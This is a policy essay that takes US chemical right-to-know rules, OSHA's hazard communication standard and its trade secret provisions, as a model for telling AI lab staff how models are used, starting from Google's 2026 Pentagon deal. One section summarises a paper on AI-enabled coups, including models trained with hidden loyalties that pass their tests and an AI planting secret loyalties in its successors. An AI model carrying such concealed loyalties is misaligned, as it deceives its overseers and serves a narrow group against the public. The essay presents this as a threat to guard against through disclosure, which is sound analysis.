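# Chemical Right-to-Know Laws and Their Trade Secret Exemptions as a Model for AI Lab Staff

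## Why give AI lab staff a right to know how models are used?

Right-to-know laws entitle workers to information about the hazardous chemicals they handle. The main one in the United States is the Hazard Communication Standard, a rule set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Employers must tell workers what hazards a product carries and how to guard against them, but manufacturers may withhold some facts as trade secrets, such as the name of an unusual ingredient in a solvent. A trade secret is confidential business information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors who do not know it. Regulators, companies, unions and courts have argued for more than forty years about what manufacturers may withhold from workers. Companies that build advanced AI now face a similar argument with their own staff about how much staff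 may know about who uses the models and for what.

### Google's classified agreement

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, many of them from its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sent a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep Google's AI out of all classified work for the US Defense Department. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported. Google signed an agreement allowing its AI in classified work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

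The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". According to wording quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight and control, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Anthropic, a rival developer, had refused similar terms in February, and the government responded by designating it a supply chain risk.

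Staff knew about the talks because the news site The Information had reported them earlier in April, but their employer had told them almost nothing. Transformer reported that Google did not tell its workers when it signed the deal, and that they learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note in the middle of a routine internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported a consensus on "lawful use of AI" but did not mention a deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, found out at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls senior managers insisting throughout March that the leadership would never accept an "all lawful use" contract. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google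 to back off on military contracts*, that many colleagues still had not heard of the deal a week after the signing.

Google responded with a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to, though the researcher who spoke to Nolan said that it never explicitly acknowledged the agreement. A spokesperson, Jenn Crider, told the press that Google still opposed using AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Before the deal, a DeepMind vice president, Tom Lue, had assured a staff meeting that Google had a "robust process" for reviewing uses, according to Telecomlive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. That assurance had some basis, since Turner, who is critical of the agreement,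 credits an internal ethics review with stopping a Google bid for a drone contract. But reviewers can't assess a use they don't know about, and Turner doubts that anyone at Google can know the uses under an "all lawful use" contract.

There are two complaints here, and they need different remedies. The first is that Google knew it had signed a contract, knew the terms, and kept them from the people who build the models. A right to know could require Google to tell its staff. The second is that Google itself may not know how its models are used. Classified work often runs on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to the supplier's own systems, and The Next Web reported that on such a network Google could see neither the queries nor the outputs. Staff had this in mind when they warned in their letter that "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop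 them", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Anthropic has had the same problem. Turner notes that its chief executive still does not know what part, if any, the company's model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

It is unclear from outside how much the suppliers can see of how their models are used. In July, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of seven companies with such agreements, including Google. She complained that neither the companies nor the Defense Department had released the full contracts, and asked what the companies' security-cleared personnel could see of the queries, data and outputs on classified systems. If those personnel can see nothing, a law requiring Google to tell its engineers everything it knows would have let them learn about the contract, but not how the Pentagon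 uses Gemini, Google's main model.

### What staff might do with the knowledge

Employees have influenced a military contract before. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles that ruled out weapons work, as The Next Web recounts. Employees still had some of that influence in 2026. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that officials worried Google might back out of a deal, as it had with Maven. According to the report, a legal brief that Google researchers had signed in support of Anthropic added to the worry.

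Google signed anyway. It had removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in 2025, and it had dismissed more than two dozen employees after protests in 2024 over its cloud contract with Israel. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had also made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2026 signatories knew enough to object before Google signed, but they failed to stop it. Anyone who argues for a right to know because informed staff will stop bad contracts has to explain why these staff could not.

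A more modest defence is that even if employees cannot change a contract, they can decide whether to keep working for the company, provided they know the contract exists. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori began to question the job after learning of Google's contract with Israel, and resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. The researcher who spoke to Nolan was similarly uneasy that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". This problem is worse with general-purpose models than in most trades. An engineer who improves a missile's guidance system knows roughly what it is for, but improving a language model's reasoning improves it for every customer, including those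 the company has not mentioned.

### The argument from AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a different kind of reason in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators need soldiers to obey and officials to carry out instructions, and any of these people may refuse or talk. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could do their work, and a small group that controlled it could seize a state with very little human help.

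The paper describes three ways control could become this narrow. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal only to them. Developers might train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass its tests and later serve whoever it was really loyal to. Or a few people might keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with sole use of a system that does AI research could have it build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, and no human colleague would be in a position to notice.

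Much of this would happen through internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. In April 2025 many employees could still use their lab's most capable models. Davidson and colleagues expected that to change, partly because companies would restrict dangerous capabilities (with exceptions for the people at the top) and partly because AI would take over the research. The second change is well under way, with AI now doing much of the leading labs' own work, including most of their coding. An engineer who builds a tool learns something about what it is for, but if a model builds it, the person who typed the request may be the only one who knows. Staff used to find out about many uses of their company's technology by carrying them out, and as they do less of the work they will find out less, unless somebody has a duty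 to tell them.

The instructions that govern a model's behaviour in a given use matter here as much as the use itself. They may be in a system prompt, which is text that an operator sets before a user's conversation, or in a behaviour specification (a "model spec"), which is a document that developers train the model to follow. Forethought gives the example of a lab that trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to obey any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management refuses because the limits would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, which could include planting a secret loyalty in its successor. A colleague who knew only that the company "uses AI for engineering" would not know that the system had been trained to obey any legal instruction.

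The paper's remedies include a specific recommendation on sharing information. AI projects should disclose:

- what their systems can do, including systems they use only internally;
- who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power;
- the model specs, and how well the models actually follow them;
- their safeguards against coups, and their own assessments of the risk.

Ideally, all this would be public, but the authors accept that publication could sometimes endanger national security, help people misuse the models or expose intellectual property. Even then, they write, it is "essential" that several trusted parties have the information. Their list starts with "a significant number of employees at the AI project", followed by government officials, legislators and expert bodies. Independent auditors should have deep enough access to check that the information is accurate and the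 redactions are appropriate. Whistleblower protection is a failsafe in case the other measures fail.

The principle is clear, but "a significant number" could mean fifty people or five thousand, and the recommendation leaves open which employees the company should tell, how soon, in how much detail, and what those employees must promise in return.

An obvious objection is that a leader who is planning a coup will not write it down for the staff to read. The authors concede that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards. They reply that some would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if little stands in their way, and that removing an established practice tends to provoke the other people who rely on it. This seems right but incomplete. Keeping a false record of what a model is doing is risky while hundreds of engineers can compare it with what they see. It gets safer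 as those engineers leave, and a right to know does little in a lab with almost no staff. So the protection is strongest early, which fits the authors' advice to have their measures in place before AI can give a coup meaningful help.

Someone who thinks the coup scenario is remote can still want the disclosure. The scenario depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and two of its three routes also need governments and armies to be using such AI. But Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that the Google employees, who were worried about surveillance and weapons, wrote in their letter that AI systems "can centralize power". They lacked much the same information: who uses the model, for what, and within which limits.

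### Knowing, warning, refusing and deciding

Disputes of this kind tend to run four different rights together.

A right to know entitles employees to facts that their employer holds. It requires the company only to disclose those facts.

A right to warn outsiders protects an employee who takes a concern to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Whistleblower laws provide some of this protection, and current and former lab employees asked for more in the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

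A right to refuse work would let an engineer turn down a task without losing their job. Liguori improvised something like it. According to Biddle, Liguori combined sick leave with holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, and resigned some months later.

A right to take part in decisions gives staff a say before the company commits itself. In the April letter, staff tried to take part without having this right, and some DeepMind staff have sought it through a union drive.

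Turner's counter-proposal to Google shows how the right to know and the right to take part in decisions can combine. It was a 25-page framework for government contracts, centred on a seven-member review body. The chief scientist would appoint the body, Google's cloud division would hold two of the seats, and no review could delay a contract by more than ten days. The body could only advise, in private, which left the decision with management. But if the leadership overrode its advice, the override would appear in a yearly transparency report to all AI employees, and the leadership could not dissolve the body without disclosing any uncorrected breaches the body had found. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the framework to two senior policy staff. Turner never received an assessment from them, and Google signed.

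The right to know demands the least of an employer among the four rights, since a company can honour it completely and still sign any contract it likes. The other three depend on it, because an engineer cannot report, refuse or vote on a use they don't know about. The anonymous researcher who spoke to Nolan seems to have reached the same view after the April defeat, and hoped that staff could use "the little leverage that exists" to get a commitment to more transparency.

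### Why chemical law is a useful comparison

Chemical workers began in a similar position. They handled products under trade names, while the manufacturers knew the ingredients and often had a commercial reason not to disclose them. The law that followed requires that workers always be told the hazards and precautions. A manufacturer may withhold an ingredient's exact identity if it meets certain conditions, but must reveal it to some people who need it for health reasons. These recipients usually sign a confidentiality agreement, promising to use the information for a stated purpose and not to pass it on. Manufacturing processes that are trade secrets stay secret.

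AI labs also hold different kinds of information. A lab's training methods resemble a manufacturing process, in that rivals would pay for them and an employee can judge whether a use is dangerous without knowing them. The fact that a model is screening surveillance data for a government looks more like information about a hazard. A company that refuses to disclose either because its work is confidential is combining questions that chemical law came to separate. Chemical law also provides decades of practice with details that Forethought's recommendation leaves open, such as who may ask for information, what reason they must give, and who checks a claim of secrecy.

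Chemical workers want to know what may injure their own lungs and skin, and the law grew out of that interest. Most of the Google signatories feared harm to other people, so their claim on their employer is different and less familiar in law, which weakens the comparison.

Government secrecy also limits what staff could be told. A company can share its trade secrets with an engineer who promises to keep them, but only the government can release classified information. No confidentiality agreement between Google and its staff could therefore give them access to what the Pentagon does on its own networks. The existence of Google's agreement with the Pentagon was not classified, and Google confirmed it to Bloomberg within about a day of signing.

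## How did workers win the right to know about chemicals, and what are they told?

In 1970 Congress gave OSHA the job of making employers warn their workers about hazards, but OSHA did not issue a general rule on chemicals until 1983. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created the agency, requires any safety standard to include labels or other warnings telling employees the hazards they face, the symptoms, the emergency treatment and the precautions. But the Act left it to OSHA to write the standards. Before the 1983 rule, apart from a few rules on particular substances, workers who wanted to know what was in a drum depended on the goodwill of their employer, who often had to rely on the supplier for the information.

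### From a recommendation to a rule

In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency that the same Act set up to advise OSHA, recommended a standard that would make employers tell workers about hazardous materials through labels and data sheets. That year OSHA appointed an advisory committee, which in June 1975 recommended a system for classifying hazards, along with labels, data sheets and training. These recommendations covered most of the present system, but OSHA did little with them.

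Members of a House subcommittee complained about the delay at hearings in 1976. The next year, the full Committee on Government Operations accused OSHA of "miserly use of its delegated powers" and urged it to make companies identify any regulated substance in the products they sold. *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter* (1985), in which the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reviewed the rule, recounts this history.

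OSHA published a proposal on 16 January 1981, in the last days of the Carter administration. It would have required employers to assess the hazards in their workplaces and put detailed labels on every container, including pipes. Manufacturers could have kept their formulas and processes secret, but not the identities of hazardous ingredients. On 12 February, under the new Reagan administration, OSHA withdrew the proposal "for further consideration of regulatory alternatives".

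Cities and states passed their own right-to-know laws without waiting for OSHA. Philadelphia passed an ordinance in 1981 after a campaign by unions and community groups. New York, New Jersey and Connecticut all had disclosure laws by the time the federal rule reached the Third Circuit appeals court, which described those laws as stricter than OSHA's rule in several respects.

OSHA tried again in March 1982. It received 221 written comments, then held 19 days of hearings in Washington, Houston, Los Angeles and Detroit, which produced 4,253 pages of transcript. The biggest change from the 1981 draft was an exception for trade secrets. OSHA issued the final rule on 25 November 1983. Manufacturers had two years to start supplying labels and data sheets, and other employers had until May 1986 to comply, twelve years after NIOSH's recommendation.

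The evidence that workers needed the rule was old and rather rough. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983), which contains the final rule, relied on a NIOSH survey from about ten years earlier. The survey indicated that about 25 million Americans, or one worker in four, might come into contact with at least one of nearly 8,000 hazards at work. OSHA also counted more than 174,000 illnesses reported in 1977 and 1978 that chemicals had most likely caused. The Chemical Specialties Manufacturers Association objected that workplaces had changed since the survey, and that data sheets had barely existed at the time. OSHA replied that nobody had better data. It also acknowledged that this rule, unlike most of its others, rested mainly on people's experience and policy recommendations and much less on scientific studies. That seems defensible, since part of the problem was that nobody had been required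 to collect or pass on the information.

### Why manufacturers came to want a federal rule

By the time of the hearings, few companies still argued against telling workers about chemical hazards. Shell told OSHA that "ignorance of workplace hazards can subject employees to unacceptable risks". The Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote that the hearings had confirmed the need for "an effective federal standard", and that nobody seriously disputed the value of well-run programmes for informing employees. The American Petroleum Institute and the National Association of Manufacturers were also supportive.

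These statements about safety may well have been sincere, but manufacturers also had a commercial reason to want a federal rule. A company that sells the same solvent in every state would rather print one label than follow different requirements in each. OSHA wrote into the rule that it displaced state law on the subject, and the Third Circuit concluded that the agency did so at least partly to spare companies the burden of multiple state laws. The judges doubted that Congress had cared much about that burden. They thought Congress wanted minimum national standards so that states with strong protections would not be at a disadvantage to states with weak ones.

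The federal rule also became easier for manufacturers to accept between 1981 and 1983. It gained the trade secret exception, and OSHA deliberately defined many duties by their results and left the method open, so that companies with good voluntary programmes could keep them largely unchanged. Because states were passing their own laws, a large manufacturer could no longer expect to avoid regulation by opposing OSHA. The state laws probably did more to win industry's support than anything said at the hearings, although the surviving statements can't prove it.

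Unions were less satisfied. The United Steelworkers and the advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the rule in court on 22 November 1983, three days before it was published. Several states also sued, mostly to save their own laws.

### The painters the rule left out

The 1983 rule protected only manufacturing employees. OSHA chose manufacturing because it had 32% of all employment but more than half of the reported illnesses from chemical exposure. Farm workers had a higher rate, but OSHA discounted it because 80% of their cases were skin complaints from handling plants, which the rule would not have addressed.

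The unions objected that a chemical does the same harm to workers in any industry. A spray painter in a factory would get data sheets and training, but one using the same product on a building site would get neither. Hospital staff also handled a greater number of toxic substances than typical factory workers did. OSHA didn't deny any of this, but answered that it was entitled to start where the need was greatest. It added that workers elsewhere would still benefit, because manufacturers would have to label every container they shipped, wherever it was going.

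The Third Circuit rejected both answers in 1985. It held that OSHA could set priorities, but once the agency had written a standard, it could leave out an industry only by explaining why the standard would not be feasible there. Showing that manufacturing was more dangerous was not enough. The argument about labels failed because the Act calls for the standard that best protects every employee, as far as feasible, and OSHA had given no reason why a construction worker needed less information than a factory worker. The court left the rule in force in manufacturing and ordered OSHA to extend it to other sectors unless the agency could explain why that was not feasible.

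New York had raised a more basic objection in the same case. It argued that a rule about communication could not be a safety standard, since telling a painter about a solvent does not remove any solvent from the air. The court accepted OSHA's finding that poor communication is itself a hazard. Workers are best placed to handle a substance safely, and they are more likely to be harmed if they don't know what it is. The right to know in American safety law rests on this idea, which is fairly demanding because it treats an employer's silence as a workplace danger even before anyone falls ill.

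OSHA was slow to comply, so the Steelworkers went back to court. In *United Steelworkers v. Pendergrass* (1987), the Third Circuit gave the agency 60 days to publish a rule for all sectors or explain why it could not. OSHA extended the standard that August. The White House budget office then used a law meant to reduce paperwork to reject parts of the extension. The Third Circuit overruled the budget office in a second *Pendergrass* decision in 1988, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1990, holding that the paperwork law covered information businesses must give the government but not information they must give their workers.

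In the 1994 version of the rule, again titled *Hazard Communication*, OSHA said it aimed to give "all employees" a right to know which chemicals they handle and what harm those chemicals can do. A construction painter now has the same protection as a factory painter, since the federal code's separate entry for construction, reproduced in FindLaw's *Hazard communication*, is a note that the requirements are identical.

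### One drum, from the factory to the spray gun

Suppose a factory blends a paint thinner, mostly toluene with a few additives, and ships a drum of it to a contractor whose painters spray steel beams on building sites. The duties below come from the current text of the rule, reproduced in ILPI's *The OSHA Hazard Communication Standard (HCS)*.

The manufacturer must first classify the thinner by working out what kinds of harm it can do and how severe they are. It has to consider the full range of available scientific literature and other evidence. It must also consider changes in the product's physical form and chemical reactions in any use it knows about or could reasonably anticipate, so if customers spray the thinner, the manufacturer has to consider the mist as well as the liquid. For the additives, it can rely on its suppliers' data sheets unless it knows or should know that one is wrong.

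The manufacturer does not have to test anything, so it can classify an ingredient that nobody has studied only on whatever evidence exists. The painter may then read a short list of hazards as a sign that the product is safe.

Next the manufacturer labels the drum. The label carries the product's name, a signal word, standard hazard statements, pictograms, precautions, and the name, address and telephone number of a company that can answer questions. The signal word is either "danger" or, for lesser hazards, "warning". A drum of toluene thinner gets "danger" and has a flame among its pictograms because the liquid and its vapour catch fire easily.

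The label has room for only a little of this information. The rest goes into a safety data sheet, called a material safety data sheet in the early rules. It has 16 sections in a fixed order. First aid is always section 4, so someone with thinner in their eyes can find it quickly, and protective equipment is always section 8. Section 3 lists the ingredients, though the manufacturer may leave out a trade secret under certain conditions. The last section gives the date of the latest revision. OSHA does not enforce the contents of the four sections on ecology, disposal, transport and other regulations because they fall outside its powers.

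The manufacturer must send the sheet to the contractor with or before the first shipment, and any distributor in between must pass it on. If a drum with a hazard label arrives without a sheet, the contractor has to get one as soon as possible. When the manufacturer learns something significant about the hazards, it has three months to add it to the sheet and six months to revise the label. It must then include the new sheet with its next shipment. A contractor who never reorders could keep using an old sheet for years without either company breaking this part of the rule, though the contractor can get a new one by asking.

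From this point most of the duties belong to the contractor, as the painters' employer. The contractor may rely on the manufacturer's classification and doesn't need to know any toxicology. But the contractor must keep the data sheet where the painters can get it from their work area during every shift. The sheet can be on a computer if the painters can open it immediately. If a crew moves between sites during a shift, the contractor can keep the sheets at the main workplace, as long as the painters can get the information immediately in an emergency.

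The contractor must also keep a written programme that lists the hazardous chemicals known to be present and explains how the contractor handles labels, data sheets and training. It has to cover unusual jobs, such as cleaning out a tank, because people get hurt doing work they rarely do. Building sites usually have several employers, and an electrician may be breathing the painter's thinner. So the programme must also set out how the contractor will give the electrician's employer access to the data sheets and tell that employer what precautions are needed.

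If a painter pours thinner from a drum into a spray gun and uses it up during the shift, the gun needs no label. But a can filled for the evening crew needs the product's name and at least a general indication of the hazards. The exception covers only the person who poured the thinner, because that person presumably knows what was in the drum.

Finally, the contractor must train the painters when they are first assigned to the work and again whenever a new kind of hazard is introduced. Training includes how to detect a leak or release (by smell or with a monitor, for example), what the chemicals can do, how the painters can protect themselves, and how to read the labels and sheets. Training can cover hazards by category, so a painter who has learned about flammable liquids does not need new training for each one. But each product's label and sheet must always give the specific facts about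 it.

### What a worker gets without asking

The painter in this example gets this information without asking for it. The manufacturer had to classify the thinner before any painter saw it, the label was on the drum when it arrived, and the contractor had to provide the training on the first day of the job. These duties apply even if there has been no complaint, accident or suspicion that something is wrong. A right that began only when a worker asked would do little for workers who did not know there was anything to ask about, which was the usual situation before 1983. OSHA had found that many employers, as well as employees, did not know that hazardous chemicals were present in their workplaces.

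A painter does have to go and look at the data sheet and ask to see the written programme, but ILPI's text attaches no conditions to either. The painter need not give a reason or sign anything, and may send a designated representative, which is a person or organisation authorised in writing to exercise the worker's rights. A recognised union counts as one automatically.

The right covers only workers who may be exposed to a hazardous chemical in normal use or in a foreseeable emergency. They do not have to show that they have been exposed. Office staff who come across hazardous chemicals only in rare, isolated instances are not covered, even if they are curious or worried about what the company makes. Employers have fewer duties in laboratories, and in warehouses that handle only sealed containers, but they must still keep the labels intact, make the data sheets they receive available and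 train their staff.

### The right to see records

A data sheet describes what toluene can do to people in general, but not how much was in the air at a painter's work site last March or what the company doctor found in that painter's blood. A separate OSHA rule, 29 CFR 1910.1020, covers access to such exposure and medical records. OSHA first issued it in 1980, three years before the Hazard Communication Standard.

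Under the records rule, current and former employees can see and copy their own medical records and the results of workplace monitoring relevant to their exposure. The employer normally has 15 working days to provide them. A union can get exposure records without each worker's permission, but it needs a worker's specific written consent to see that worker's medical records. Employers must keep exposure records for at least 30 years, and medical records for the length of the person's employment plus 30 years, because diseases such as cancer may appear decades after exposure. An employer may throw away an old data sheet only if it keeps some record of what the substance was and where and when it was used.

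Under the records rule, workers have to ask for the information, although the employer must remind them every year that the records exist. A more serious limit, as the Third Circuit pointed out, is that the rule gives access to records the employer already keeps for other purposes. Unless another OSHA standard requires air monitoring, an employer may never have measured the air and so have no measurements to hand over. The Hazard Communication Standard is more burdensome for companies because it makes them produce information that might not otherwise exist. The two rules work best together, because a painter can learn from the data sheet that toluene is hazardous and from the monitoring results whether there was much of it in the air.

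### The 2012 and 2024 revisions

For the standard's first three decades, manufacturers largely chose how to lay out their own labels and data sheets. In 2012 OSHA aligned the standard with the third revision of the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals that countries around the world have adopted. That change introduced the 16 fixed sections, the signal words and the pictograms. It also required manufacturers to assign each hazard to a defined class and category and use the set wording for it, where before they could describe the danger in their own words.

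The United Nations updates its system every two years, and OSHA has not kept pace. OSHA's next revision, which mainly follows the seventh UN revision, came out on 20 May 2024 and took effect that July. It changed how manufacturers classify some chemicals and what some labels must contain, and it added rules for containers too small to carry a full label. According to the Institute of Hazardous Materials Management (IHMM), a company that learns of a new hazard also no longer has to relabel warehouse containers already packed for shipment if it sends an updated label with each one.

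In January 2026, four days before companies' first compliance deadline, OSHA postponed all four deadlines by four months. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026) explains that the agency had not finished its guidance in time for anyone to use it. A week before the postponement, OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard; Corrections* (2026), the second set of corrections, listed many small mistakes in the 2024 text. The deadlines are now as follows.

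| Who must comply | Single substances | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, importers and distributors | 19 May 2026 (previously 19 January 2026) | 19 November 2027 (previously 19 July 2027) |
| Employers, for any needed changes to workplace labels, written programmes and training | 20 November 2026 (previously 20 July 2026) | 19 May 2028 (previously 19 January 2028) |

Until the relevant date, a company may follow the 2012 version, the 2024 version or a combination of the two. Workers keep their right to a label, a data sheet and training in the meantime. How up to date the classification behind them has to be depends on which version the company follows.

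The deadlines have not been postponed again. The lawyer Bergeson (2026), in *Revised HCS November 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching*, gave the same employer dates on 9 November, and the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026) still listed the November dates later that month. Both deadlines for single substances have passed. The thinner in the example is a mixture, so its manufacturer has until November 2027 to make the label and data sheet comply.

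Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that suppliers had not revised 50.7% of more than 4 million current American data sheets since the new rule took effect. The figure comes from SDS Manager, which sells software for managing data sheets and so has an interest in making the problem look large. The unrevised sheets are concentrated among mixtures, whose deadlines have not yet passed, so the figure is not a count of violations.

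More worryingly, only about one in five of the sheets that employers have on file dates from after the new rule. Suppliers have revised roughly half of their sheets, so many of the new ones have evidently not reached the binders and shared folders that workers use, as one would expect when suppliers send updates with the next order. A painter can check the revision date in section 16, but an old date alone won't show whether the supplier has since issued a newer sheet.

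## How can a chemical company keep a trade secret and still warn its workers?

A chemical company can tell workers how an ingredient may harm them without telling them what the ingredient is. The trade secret rules in paragraph (i) of the Hazard Communication Standard rely on this distinction. They set out what a manufacturer may leave off the safety data sheet and how workers and health professionals can get that information when they need it.

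Suppose the drum of paint thinner contains 8% of an additive that helps sprayed paint dry evenly. The manufacturer spent years finding the additive and does not want rivals to know what it is.

### What the data sheet may leave out

In section 3 of the data sheet, which lists the ingredients, the manufacturer may withhold the additive's specific chemical identity and the amount of additive in the thinner. The specific chemical identity is the name, registry number or anything else that shows exactly which substance it is.

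Under the text of the rule on ILPI's site, the manufacturer must be able to support its trade secret claim. It does not have to send OSHA evidence beforehand, so a false claim can stand until somebody challenges it. Section 3 must also state that the manufacturer is withholding something. OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026), the manual its inspectors have used since May, requires the words "trade secret", so an entry that just reads "proprietary" breaks the rule. If the manufacturer withholds the registry number, it must print another identifier, such as its own product number for the additive, and say whose number it is. A doctor who telephones the company can then specify the ingredient.

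The sheet must always describe the additive's properties and effects, including any liver damage it can cause. It must also give any recognised exposure limit, which is the highest concentration of a substance that should be in the air workers breathe. OSHA's *Criteria for trade secret status* (2001), a letter interpreting the rule, gave the same instruction. A limit could help a rival guess the ingredient, since the published lists give limits by substance, but OSHA evidently accepts that risk.

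A painter who follows the sheet may lose little by not knowing the additive's name, but cannot check whether the sheet is right. According to OSHA (1985), unions wanted the names in the early 1980s so that they could evaluate the hazards independently. A toxicologist who knows the name can look for studies that the manufacturer missed or misread. Without the name, everyone has to trust the company that sells the product. This is the main drawback of allowing secret ingredients, and the rest of paragraph (i) grants rights of access to limit it.

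### The thirteen ranges

Under the 2024 revision, a company that keeps the exact percentage of an ingredient secret must still give one of 13 fixed ranges: 0.1–1%, 0.5–1.5%, 1–5%, 3–7%, 5–10%, 7–13%, 10–30%, 15–40%, 30–60%, 45–70%, 60–80%, 65–85% and 80–100%.

The ranges overlap, and the company must use the narrowest one that fits. The additive at 8% falls within both 5–10% and 7–13%. The first is narrower, so the data sheet shows 5–10%.

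The amount of an ingredient may also vary between batches. If the additive varied from 4% to 9%, no single range would contain it. For amounts between 0.1% and 30%, the manufacturer may join two neighbouring ranges, here 3–7% and 5–10%, and print 3–10%. It may not include a range that lies wholly outside the true figures, so it can't pad the entry to mislead rivals. The rule doesn't offer the option of joining ranges above 30%. If the main solvent varied from 55% to 75%, no range would fit, and the manufacturer would apparently have to print the true figures or something narrower than a fixed range.

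The concentration ranges don't go below 0.1%, so according to OSHA's manual, a company can't keep a concentration that low secret if the ingredient contributes to the product's classification as a health hazard. The company can still withhold the ingredient's name.

For many purposes a range is good enough. A safety specialist who assumed that the thinner contained 10% of the additive would overestimate the amount by a quarter, which is a safe mistake. But the ranges are proportionally wider for small amounts. The top of the 0.1–1% range is ten times the bottom, while the top of the 80–100% range is only a quarter more than the bottom. This is unfortunate because an ingredient that matters at half a percent is likely to be potent.

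Still, the ranges are an improvement. In the 1980s the standard did not require companies to disclose percentages. Just before the 2024 revision, a company could claim the exact percentage as confidential without giving one of these ranges instead. OSHA took the ranges from a list that Health Canada uses, partly so that American and Canadian rules would match, according to Chemical Processing's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*. But the revision also lets companies claim an ingredient's true concentration range as a secret, as well as its exact percentage, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard*. Painters may not see the new ranges on the thinner's data sheet until the November 2027 deadline for mixtures.

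### When a doctor needs the name immediately

Suppose a painter collapses while cleaning a tank, and the doctor suspects an additive. If the doctor decides that this is a medical emergency and that treatment depends on knowing the exact ingredient or its concentration, the manufacturer must disclose it immediately. The manufacturer can ask for a written explanation and a confidentiality agreement only afterward, as soon as circumstances permit. Any other licensed health care professional treating the patient has the same power.

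The manufacturer cannot challenge the decision that there is an emergency. If it refuses to disclose the chemical's name, under OSHA's manual officials should telephone the company, obtain a subpoena and, if that fails, go straight to federal court. OSHA can also cite the company for a willful violation, which carries heavier penalties than an ordinary one.

This gives one doctor a lot of power over a company's secret, but the patient might die if the company could argue first. Even if the doctor is wrong about the emergency, the doctor learns the chemical's name in confidence, and the company can afterwards get a signed promise to keep it secret.

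### One painter's request

Most needs are less urgent. Suppose another painter has a rash on both hands despite wearing the gloves the contractor supplies, and wants to know whether the additive gets through them. Glove makers publish test results for named chemicals, but the data sheet doesn't name the additive.

The painter has to ask the manufacturer in writing, or have a union or other designated representative do it. The letter must include a statement of need, which describes in reasonable detail at least one of seven health reasons for wanting the information:

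- to assess the hazards of chemicals that workers will be exposed to;
- to sample the workplace air, or assess someone else's sampling;
- to carry out medical checks before workers start a job or at intervals afterwards;
- to treat exposed workers;
- to choose or assess protective equipment;
- to design or assess engineering controls, such as ventilation, or other protective measures;
- to study the health effects of exposure.

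Assessing gloves is on the list, but the painter must also explain in detail why the chemical's exact identity is essential. Paragraph (i) names four kinds of information that a company might offer instead: the chemical's properties and effects, ways to control exposure, ways to monitor it, and ways to diagnose and treat the harm. The painter has to show that these would not be enough, and has a decent argument, because a painter can't tell from advice to wear solvent-resistant gloves whether a particular glove resists a particular additive. But explaining why you need a fact you don't yet know is awkward, and a union safety officer would probably write a better letter than a painter working alone.

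The letter must also describe how the painter will keep the information confidential, and the painter must sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement can restrict the use of the name to the health purpose in the letter. It can also set in advance what the painter would owe for a leak, if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the likely damage. The manufacturer may not require the painter to post a penalty bond, according to a clause quoted in the Third Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter* (1985). But a reasonable estimate of a chemical company's losses could be far more than a painter could pay, which might discourage some people from signing.

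The agreement forbids the painter from sharing the chemical's name without permission, except with OSHA. The painter must tell the manufacturer before or at the same time as giving OSHA the name. A coworker with the same rash would have to make a separate request unless the agreement allowed the painter to share the name.

If the manufacturer refuses, it must reply in writing within 30 days. The reply must provide evidence that the additive's identity is a trade secret, give specific reasons for refusing, and explain in detail how other information could meet the painter's need. For example, if the manufacturer has tested several gloves against the thinner, it could say which ones worked. That would probably satisfy the painter, who wanted safe gloves.

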